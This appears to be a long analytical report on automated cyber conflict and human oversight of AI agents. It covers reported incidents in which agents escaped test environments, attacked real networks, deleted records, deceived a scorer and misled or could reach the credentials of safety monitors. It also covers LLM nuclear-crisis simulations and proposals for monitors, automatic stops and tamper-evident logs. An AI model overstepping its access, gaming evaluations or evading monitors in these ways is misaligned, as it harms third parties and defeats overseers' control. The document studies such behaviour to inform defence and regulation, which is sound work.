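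Since July, Anthropic has tried to stop its agents earlier. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it is automatic, it can act at the agent's speed. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents. Anthropic already knew about those attacks, so the tests are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind.

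### How these cases became public

The July incidents came to light because one disclosure led to another. Hugging Face announced a break-in, which allowed OpenAI to recognize four days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its transcripts and notify organizations that had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had stayed silent, OpenAI might still have found the stolen credentials after its own alert, but Anthropic would have had less reason to look.

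Someone had to detect and disclose each published case, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen or succeed. The public record probably overrepresents attacks by hosted models, whose developers can search old transcripts, and underrepresents attacks by open models run in private. It also overrepresents noisy attackers, because an agent that entered a network quietly and left no files on a shared server could remain unknown to both its victim and its developer.

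Companies also have reasons to present their own incidents favourably. Anthropic's July post contrasted its cases with OpenAI's and emphasized that its newest model had stopped. Its September assessment was harsher and disclosed for the first time that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. A company's embarrassing admissions, such as that it decided to continue on 27 June, are more credible than its claims that the damage was limited.

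Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't remove it. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could study, supplied their data and could redact non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

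## Theory and simulation of escalation between automated systems

None of the contests, matches or incidents so far clearly shows two automated systems driving each other to escalate. The contests gave systems almost no opportunity to do so, and in the real incidents no defender struck back automatically. The case for expecting escalation rests on a general argument, a comparison with financial markets, and simulations in which language models play governments.

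### The argument and its weak points

According to the argument, automated attack and defence could grow into a serious conflict that neither owner wanted. It has four premises:

1. Each side's system reacts faster than people can intervene.
2. Its reactions depend on uncertain judgements about who acted.
3. Some reactions harm third parties or look like attacks.
4. Nothing in the exchange makes either side stop.

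If all four premises hold, a false alarm may be enough to start a conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if combatants have policies of automatic retaliation, an accident could become full-scale war before humans intervene. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which militaries program "red lines" into fleets of drones. One border violation sets off a response that crosses a deeper line, and so on until almost everyone is dead. That scenario assumes the premises, each of which is open to dispute.

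Governments have wanted defences that act without waiting for a person. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks by itself. But an exchange becomes too fast for people to follow only if both sides are fast, and the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, warned in a 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The recorded conflicts, including the Hugging Face intrusion and the four-move exchange of 2016, have also been fairly slow. However, a company that leaves its alerts unread over a weekend can fail to keep up with even a slow intruder.

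Speed may also affect leaders' decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that the fear of losing quickly could tempt a state to escalate early, but it also raises the possibility that autonomous systems could give leaders more time. For example, an automatic defence that contains an intrusion gives its owner less reason to hurry.

The premise that attribution is uncertain has the best support, including the Hugging Face case, where an automatic counterattack would have hit the wrong party. But a defensive program often doesn't need to know who is attacking, because it can revoke a stolen password or isolate a machine regardless. Misidentifying the attacker is dangerous mainly when a program strikes back. The program's owner could require strong evidence before it does, but if it has to wait days for that evidence, it no longer reacts at machine speed.

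Many defensive acts also threaten no one. A patch changes only the defender's own software, and an opponent that loses access because of it has not been attacked. The third premise therefore applies to fewer reactions, such as disabling an outside machine or blocking a whole network along with its innocent users. Some milder acts are ambiguous. A defender that probes an unknown machine to identify its user may look like an intruder to the machine's owner.

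An exchange of attacks may end even if nobody intervenes. An attacker can run out of known flaws to exploit, and a target that has gone offline can't strike back. Many scholars of cyber conflict also point out that states have spied on and sabotaged one another for decades but have seldom answered a cyberattack with something clearly worse.

That record is a good reason to doubt that escalation is the normal outcome. It is weaker evidence about automated exchanges, because in those cases people decided how to respond, often over weeks, and could choose to do nothing. A program has only the restraint its makers built into it. But officials who hold back from retaliating may also choose not to automate it. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) leaves open whether the technology will bring more low-level skirmishes or destabilizing conflicts between major powers.

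The argument is strongest for programs that decide on their own to attack outside machines, and it gives little reason to fear programs that only repair and protect their owner's systems.

### An illustration with two responders

Suppose Alder and Birch, the contestants from the Locker example, now run real networks. Each has a program that responds to an attack by disabling some of the apparent attacker's computers. An accident on Alder's side disables ten of Birch's computers, and Birch's program retaliates. The scenario and its numbers are invented.

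The exchange dies out if each reply does 0.8 times as much harm as the act it answers, but grows if each does 1.2 times as much.

| Strength of each reply | First act | 5th reply | 10th reply | 20th reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the act it answers | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 times the act it answers | 10 | 24.9 | 61.9 | 383.4 |

In the first case, the total harm never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 computers, however long the exchange lasts. In the second, it passes 2,200 by the 20th reply, which takes 40 seconds at one reply every two seconds.

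Whether the harm grows or shrinks depends on the product of the two programs' multipliers, even if one program is more forceful than the other. If Birch's program replies at half strength and Alder's at 1.8 times, the product is 0.9 and the harm slowly shrinks. If Alder's program replies at 2.2 times instead, the product is 1.1 and the harm grows. Each owner can set their own program's multiplier in advance but can only guess at the other's.

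Harm to bystanders can turn a shrinking exchange into a growing one. Suppose each reply does 0.8 times as much harm to the apparent attacker as the strike it answers, and another 0.3 times as much to a third company, whose program retaliates in the same way. Total harm then grows by 10% at each step, even though every program does less harm to its supposed attacker than its own company suffered.

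Real replies would vary in strength, and the growth would stop when the programs ran out of targets or somebody disconnected them. Nobody has published measurements of these multipliers for real systems.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of fast automated systems interacting badly is from the US stock market. On 6 May 2010, share indices fell about 5 per cent in five minutes and then rebounded. *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule issued by the market's regulator, the SEC, records that more than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60 per cent. Some shares that had cost $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less.

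Traders had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe. Buyers were already scarce when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the futures regulator, the CFTC. E-minis track the S&P 500 share index. The table combines the timeline in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* with US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who spoke for CME, the exchange where E-minis trade.

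| New York time | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2.32 to 2.45 p.m. | The firm's program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2.45.28 | The price falls 12.75 points in about half a second, and CME's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| Next three minutes | The price rises by more than 40 points |
| 2.51 | The selling program stops |

CME had designed the pause to give buyers time to return, and the timing suggests it worked. The selling program kept running after the pause. If it sold all 75,000 contracts, it sold more than half of them during the recovery, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the program that had started the decline. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME had an interest in crediting it. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

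The E-mini pause applied to only one exchange. Chilton describes how traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes. In FOW's timeline, a second shortage of buyers began at 2.45, about when the pause took effect.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared E-mini trading on the day of the crash with the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The crash was therefore not simply a case of programs responding to one another with ever stronger moves. Programs can be part of a crash while behaving much as they do on an ordinary day, so a monitor that looked only for unusual behaviour by each program might have missed the problem.

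### Five months to reconstruct an afternoon

The regulators published a preliminary report within weeks but could not yet say what had caused the crash. By early July, the CFTC's staff had analysed the complete list of buy and sell orders for E-minis, which traded in one place. Shares traded in many places, and the SEC's staff needed nearly five months to rebuild the equivalent lists from four exchanges' data and more than 5.3 billion records. Even then, they estimated they had only 90 per cent of the day's activity.

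They had tried to use the markets' existing audit trails but could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. Those records also generally listed the broker who handled an order, not the customer behind it.

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a shared audit trail covering every US stock market. The rule it adopted in July 2012 required synchronized clocks, an identifier for each customer, and a record of every order from its creation to its cancellation or completion. The SEC dropped its original demand for real-time reports and accepted them by 8 a.m. the next trading day, so regulators could use the trail to reconstruct a crash but not to intervene during one.

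Building the trail was slow. The SEC's page *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* shows that the exchanges and other self-regulating bodies submitted their plan in September 2014. The SEC's chairman was still issuing updates on the project in March 2020.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) uses "flash war" for a military version of a flash crash, and points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel and wants militaries to learn from the safeguards that financial regulators introduced.

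The main difference is that a market has a central operator. Every E-mini order passed through CME's computers, so CME could pause all buyers and sellers at once, without anyone's consent and without knowing who was at fault. Neither Alder nor Birch has to fear the other gaining an advantage during a pause that binds both. DARPA had similar power over the 2016 final, but no one has it over two hostile networks on the internet.

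Traders also have different incentives from attackers. They compete, but they need the market to keep working, and a very low price attracts buyers who can reverse the fall. Attackers don't usually help a network they have damaged. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, but defenders can't undo the theft of a secret.

Regulators can order traders to keep records and hand them over. Even so, the SEC found cases in which one firm reported sending an order and another had no record of receiving it, and nobody corrected the mismatch. Opponents in a cyber conflict have no duty to share records with each other. If reconstructing events took five months in a regulated market, it could take much longer between enemies, or fail.

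The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together do harm that no owner intended, and that a short pause may help. It provides little evidence about how often or how strongly hostile systems would retaliate.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have studied retaliation by having language models play governments, though the early studies, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models ran eight imaginary nations and could choose actions including trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions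 were rare.

A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros used a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against uncooperative ones, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores.

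Payne (2026) then simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games. Payne found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Their mildest action was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

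These results fit the premise that nothing in an exchange makes either side stop. But the game may have discouraged concessions, since it tracked territory and always produced a winner. Deadlines also seem to have mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, after escalating much further. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other scenario details.

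The simulation also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that both games ended immediately, so the players had no chance to respond to learning that it was an accident. It also criticizes Payne for writing that GPT had "proved willing" to go that far.

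### How stable the choices are

Payne's results come from only 21 games, so chance could have influenced them a good deal. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about the danger, then asked each version five times with the options in random order.

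The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers about escalation. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended use less than 2 per cent of the time. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

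The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An owner who saw an automated responder show restraint in one test would therefore learn little about what it would do next time. However, no opponent responded to the models' choices in this study, so it can't show whether one move leads to a stronger one.

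*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students on US university courses. The models received the same briefings and lists of actions that the students had used in four crisis exercises. They chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students' choices also became moderately more severe. Some of the escalation may therefore come from the unfolding scenario rather than from anything peculiar to language models. The students weren't experienced officials, so matching their behavior would not show that a model was safe.

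### Why the models escalate

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think the models escalate largely because of the texts they were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while doubts expressed in private rarely reach the training data.

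In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the design of wargames causes the escalation seen in them. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The states avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started a nuclear war only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

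They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free choice of moves. They don't claim to have settled the question. They propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model could learn the methods from its training texts and use them to pursue its goal.

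### From simulated crises to computer networks

These simulations are weak predictors of what agents would do in a technical conflict. In Payne's game, a model read a description of a national crisis and chose an action labelled as a threat or a strike. An agent defending a network receives alerts and chooses commands. It could disable a machine that a hospital depends on without assessing whether this counts as escalation. How readily a model threatens nuclear war in a game may therefore not predict how carefully it would manage a network.

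The simulations also leave out speed. Their players take turns, and the software waits for both to respond, so any misjudgement comes from the model or the scenario rather than a lack of time. The players also know who their opponent is, so the games don't test retaliation against the wrong party. Payne's accidents come closest to testing this, because the victim knows who acted but not whether the act was deliberate.

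Models may also behave differently if they believe nothing real is at stake. The reverse may also be a concern, since Mythos 5 attacked real systems in Anthropic's tests after reasoning that they were simulated. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

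The importance of goals may carry over better than the rates of nuclear use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to deceive a scorer, and some attackers in the Alias Robotics matches attacked the exercise platform after a defender blocked them. In both cases, agents pursuing an assigned task went beyond the intended target. Both fit League and Dawson's suspicion that an instruction to succeed can matter more than a general disposition to fight, though neither shows retaliation.

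Researchers could test this more directly by putting two automated responders and a bystander on an isolated network, starting with a small accident, and comparing the harm from each reply with the harm that prompted it. Many runs would give a rough estimate of the multipliers in the Alder and Birch example. Researchers could repeat the test with and without an instruction to win, and with the source of the accident hidden. None of the simulations described here measured these multipliers.

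## Rules and proposals for human oversight at machine speed

Nobody can pause both sides of a conflict between hostile networks the way a stock exchange can pause all its traders, so rules have to work on each owner separately. Governments and researchers have proposed four main ways for an owner to keep control: have a person approve each action, set limits in advance with an automatic stop, use automated monitors that alert people, or keep protected records for later replay. Laws already require some of these for certain kinds of AI, but mostly don't cover programs that attack or defend networks.

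### What the law requires

Most governments first responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while the European Union chose binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 has four articles on oversight of "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
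- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs, override its output and bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it requires a human on the loop.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them:

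| High-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The listed uses had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Other systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

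Even after these dates, the duties probably won't cover most of these agents. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers AI in power, water and digital infrastructure only where the AI is a safety component, and recital 55, which guides interpretation, excludes from that category components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only defended a power station's network probably wouldn't qualify, but one that also ran the station's safety controls might.

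US defence policy has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version, from 2012, had the same exclusion. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) linked it to the Pentagon's interest in responding quickly to computer threats.

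Removing the exclusion would change less than one might expect. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive's 2023 update, pointed out that the directive had never required a human in the loop. It mainly required a rigorous review by senior officials before anyone developed an autonomous weapon. Other orders may also restrict military cyber operations, but many of them are secret.

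### A person approves each action

The United States does require approval when private companies break into criminals' computers for the government. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August, sets up a programme for vetted companies that works as follows:

1. A company proposes an operation against a foreign criminal group, either to spy on its systems or to disrupt them.
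2. Officials check that the operation won't interfere with the work of other agencies.
3. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, coordinate their decision and give written approval and direction.
4. The company acts under government supervision. If it discovers that it has exceeded the approved limits, it must stop and report this immediately.

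The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack under international law.

This process would be far too slow for a defender under attack, but it isn't meant for that situation, and companies may still carry out other lawful defensive operations without it. The delay is also useful when an operation targets other people's computers, because it gives investigators time to find out who owns them.

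However, under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This favours going ahead when they are unsure who is responsible, and a mistake could lead them to attack a state. Requiring a person's approval gives time for caution, but the outcome also depends on the standard of evidence that person must apply.

For organizations using agents on their own networks, the main official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends, but does not legally require, human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. It also recommends that the people who design or run the system, not the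 agent, decide which actions need approval.

Limiting approval to a few actions greatly reduces the workload. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions. If the company's defences had replied once to each, and a person had needed four minutes to review each reply, the approvals would have taken 512 hours. If only one reply in a hundred had needed approval, they would have taken about five hours.

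Five hours of approvals could still fail if the person stopped reading the requests. In Tang and colleagues' contest study, participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of an assistant's suggestions. An attacker could encourage this by triggering many harmless requests, and an agent could describe a dangerous action as routine. The best remedy is to keep requests rare and show the approver evidence that doesn't come from the agent. An approver must also be available at all hours.

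In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for the government's own use of AI, instead gives a human on the loop as an example of suitable oversight. The two may be compatible, since an agency could supervise most tasks live and require approval for the riskiest.

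### Limits with an automatic stop

An owner can also approve a type of action in advance. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments authorize defensive agents to take a few narrow actions immediately, such as blocking connections, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating machines. An agent would need separate government authorization to enter an adversary's network or one in another country. Baldoni would also let companies restrict or suspend agents they host once those agents cross agreed thresholds.

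Birch's owner could apply this to the program defending its network:

1. The owner lists the permitted actions, such as isolating up to five of Birch's own machines for ten minutes each.
2. A separate piece of software, which the defending program cannot change, checks every action against the list.
3. Permitted actions go ahead immediately. Forbidden ones fail, and anything not on the list waits for a person.
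4. If the program keeps attempting forbidden actions, the software withdraws its permissions and alerts the owner.

The checks add little delay because a computer can compare an action with a list much faster than a person can. But the limits work only in situations the owner has foreseen. In Anthropic's incidents, the developers believed their test had no internet access, so they had not prepared for what the models would do online.

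A program may also cause harm through a series of permitted steps. Birch's program might isolate five machines, wait ten minutes and isolate another five, until every machine in the company had been offline at some point during the day. Irregular, the company behind the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, therefore recommends in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that controls cover sequences of actions.

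An automatic stop can also help an attacker. If Alder discovers what makes Birch's program shut down, it can trigger the stop and then attack an undefended network. The best answer is a partial stop. For example, Birch's program could lose all permission to access outside machines but continue to cancel stolen passwords. The five countries' guidance similarly recommends letting agents keep some functions when others fail.

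A ban on outside action would also prevent escalation like that in the two-responder example. If Birch's program never strikes back, its multiplier is zero, so the product of the two multipliers is also zero, even if Alder's program is very aggressive. Alder could still launch new attacks, but the two programs would not escalate each other's attacks. This is a rare case where one owner can stop escalation without the other's agreement.

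### Whether defenders should act without approval

Baldoni would delegate defence mainly because an attack at machine speed needs a defence of comparable speed. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid, where an operator may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. A rule that required approval in such a case would in effect prevent the operator from isolating the substation in time.

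In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promises to adopt agents quickly for both network defence and disruption, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute are more cautious. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they argue that the technology is developing faster than the means of using it responsibly, and they include operators' lack of trust in agents among the problems.

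The recorded cases partly support the argument from speed. Removing Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI faster would have protected at least some of the 15 systems that ran it. At Hugging Face, though, even a defence at human speed could have limited the damage.

*Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* (Hakmeh, 2026) reports that AI has made attacks easier to launch, but that most still exploit old and familiar weaknesses. Defenders could fix many of these long before an attack, without having to make decisions in milliseconds.

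Automated defenders also make harmful mistakes. In the Alias Robotics matches, they often broke the services they were protecting. On a power grid, isolating a healthy substation could cut off electricity to thousands of people. The substation example therefore supports automating a response only where the owner has tested it and can quickly undo it. A simple fixed rule may be safer than a language model, which can respond differently to the same situation.

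The five countries' agencies would delegate less to agents than Baldoni would. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out putting one in charge of defending a hospital. They also support using monitoring data for rapid responses, so their guidance does not rule out all automatic defence. The guidance does not make clear how much an agent may do when both acting and waiting are risky.

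In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) call for international limits on autonomous cyber weapons, including clear prohibitions on autonomous operations that target hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear weapons. At a minimum, they would require political approval and a documented risk assessment before any high-risk deployment. Approval would be given once per deployment, so it wouldn't slow the agent's individual actions.

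*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that fully autonomous military agents could lead to catastrophe, but that states are likely to develop them anyway. Its proposed remedies include keeping the agents away from rogue actors, building AI defences and making infrastructure less dependent on digital systems.

A ban on autonomy would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell how autonomous an attack was. Hugging Face's timeline described a single agent, when about 700 had taken part. A state accused of using a forbidden agent could say that a person had chosen each step, and the victim might not be able to disprove this from its logs. A ban on attacking hospitals by any means would be easier to check, since investigators would need to identify the target and the attacker but not how much a machine had done. Csernatoni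 and Pawlak also concede that Europe's campaign for limits would need to be backed by credible deterrence.

Baldoni wants speed mainly for defenders acting on their own systems, while Csernatoni and Pawlak's red lines concern attacks on other people's systems, so the two positions are largely compatible. They disagree about automatic action against an outside machine, even to stop an attack in progress. The case for forbidding such action is strong as long as a defender can mistake another victim for the attacker. At Hugging Face, an automatic counterattack would have hit another victim for this reason.

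### Monitors that alert people

Csernatoni and Pawlak's larger complaint is that Europe checks AI at the wrong time. In their view, EU rules were designed for human operators and for software that behaves the same way every time. Certification works well for such software because an inspector can test it before sale. But an agent's behaviour varies with its tools and what it reads, so an agent that passes a test today may be unsafe next month. An attacker may also misdirect a trusted agent without any break-in for traditional tools to detect.

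Some proposals would require oversight to continue while an agent runs, with live monitoring, clear limits, logs, incident reports and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. They would place more of this burden on the organizations that deploy agents, because developers' safety training cannot reliably prevent misuse.

The diagnosis has held up well. The paper came out a week before Hugging Face discovered its intruder, and in both that case and Anthropic's the trouble arose while the agents were running. The paper describes the remedy in less detail, leaving out who would watch the monitors, how quickly they would have to respond and what evidence would justify suspending an agent.

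Under the five countries' more detailed guidance, monitors would record an agent's tool use, reasoning and permission changes, and compare these with its approved goals and normal behaviour. They would also check whether the agent's actions match its stated intentions. A mismatch would alert a person or pause the agent.

A monitor that only watches need not delay the agent much, although Wong and Chen found that detailed recording can. If the monitor must approve each action before it happens, the agent has to wait every time. An owner could reduce this delay by having the monitor block only dangerous types of action and examine the rest afterwards.

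The agencies admit that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Automated monitors reduce how much people have to read, but they can still produce thousands of alerts, as one did in the Alias Robotics matches. A false explanation can also mislead them, as it did one of Anthropic's monitors in the Mythos 5 case.

An agent may even interfere with the monitor, since OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The guidance recommends several independent monitors that check an agent's reports against the system's own logs. Multiple monitors help only if they fail in different ways, because two built on the same model might both fail to flag the same bad justification.

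Responders can also fail to act on a correct alert. OpenAI's responders investigated one on 27 June and let the test continue. It would be better if an alert paused the agent by default until someone had explained its behaviour. False alarms would then stop the agent unnecessarily, which may be acceptable in a test but dangerous when the agent is defending a live network. For a defending agent, the pause could apply only to new or high-impact actions.

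### Europe's dependence on foreign models

An agent's owner can monitor it and still lose access to it. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that European organizations rely on American models whose terms the US government can change. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled both models for every customer. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous lethal targeting and domestic mass surveillance.

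If a European hospital's defence depended on a model that became unavailable during an attack, the hospital would lose that defence without having decided to stop it. The same could happen if an American agency persuaded a supplier to loosen its safeguards. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that Europe invest in its own defensive AI, backup systems and faster recovery, without trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. The EU helped fund their paper, which may have influenced their call for more European investment, but the June order is strong evidence of the risk.

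An organization can also keep control over access by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. But it must then supply the computing power and safeguards itself.

### Records for later replay

Of these measures, protected records slow a defender the least, but they cannot stop an attack. They let people establish what happened and improve the limits for next time. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to the logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Their guidance gives the example of an update agent asked to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". If its permissions allow both, the agent may destroy the evidence while appearing to do routine maintenance.

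A common way to reveal tampering is to include in each log entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, it no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 501. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the owner regularly sends the latest one to an outside organization. DARPA used the same principle in 2016 when it published fingerprints of its plans before the contest.

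If the owner sends a fingerprint once a minute, an intruder might still rewrite the last minute of records undetected. That could hide many actions, since some agents in the Alias Robotics tests used about 45 tools a minute. Sending fingerprints more often shortens the period an intruder could rewrite but requires a constant connection, which an attacker might cut. The missing fingerprints would then at least show when the trouble began.

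A fingerprint shows that a record hasn't changed since it was deposited, but an agent could have deposited a false account of its actions. Investigators therefore also need records from the operating system and the network. To replay a decision, they need the same version of the model, all the input it had received and enough runs to allow for variation in its behaviour.

Companies must also keep records long enough for someone to look for them. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a company following that minimum could have deleted some of them by then. Six months looks too short for agents that can reach outside networks, although longer storage costs more and exposes more private data.

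### Identifying agents

A protected log is much more useful if it shows which agent did what. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST began an initiative on verifying the identity of AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. The five countries' agencies recommend that each agent have its own secret key, which works like a signature that others can check but not copy. The owner keeps a register of approved agents and their permissions, and its systems refuse requests from unlisted agents.

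Such a scheme could have helped OpenAI, whose agents shared a single login on the server they took over. Separate keys would have made it easier to trace each action to an agent. They would not have shown why the agent acted, and a stolen key would have pointed to the wrong agent.

Registration would do less for a victim, because a hostile agent has no reason to register. Websites and companies could refuse unregistered agents, but an attacker could steal a registered identity or pose as a human visitor. Registration is therefore better suited to holding cooperative owners to account than to identifying who was behind an attack.

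Identifying an agent can also expose its owner's private life. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents. A website that could link all of an agent's activity to a named person could learn a great deal about that person. A register could reduce the risk by giving websites temporary identifiers and revealing the owner only under a legal order, but the register would then be an attractive target for attackers.

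### Sharing incident records

A victim and an operator often hold different parts of the evidence. Csernatoni and Pawlak want shared channels for reporting strange behaviour by agents, and common standards for classifying failures. Under their proposal, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would lead this work with national response teams and industry groups. They argue that authorities could then distinguish an isolated malfunction from the start of a wider campaign. Irregular also wants companies and governments to share more information about unusual patterns.

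The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this, because the attribution depended on OpenAI getting in touch. If companies had exchanged information regularly, they might have made the link sooner, even without sharing complete logs. They could compare fingerprints of stolen access keys and share further details only after a match.

Complete logs would be much harder to share because they may contain customers' documents, passwords and instructions, and details of unrepaired flaws. Companies also fear lawsuits and embarrassment. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) observes that AI companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. An independent body could receive the sensitive records and publish only its findings, but it would need the legal power to demand the records and enough staff to read them.

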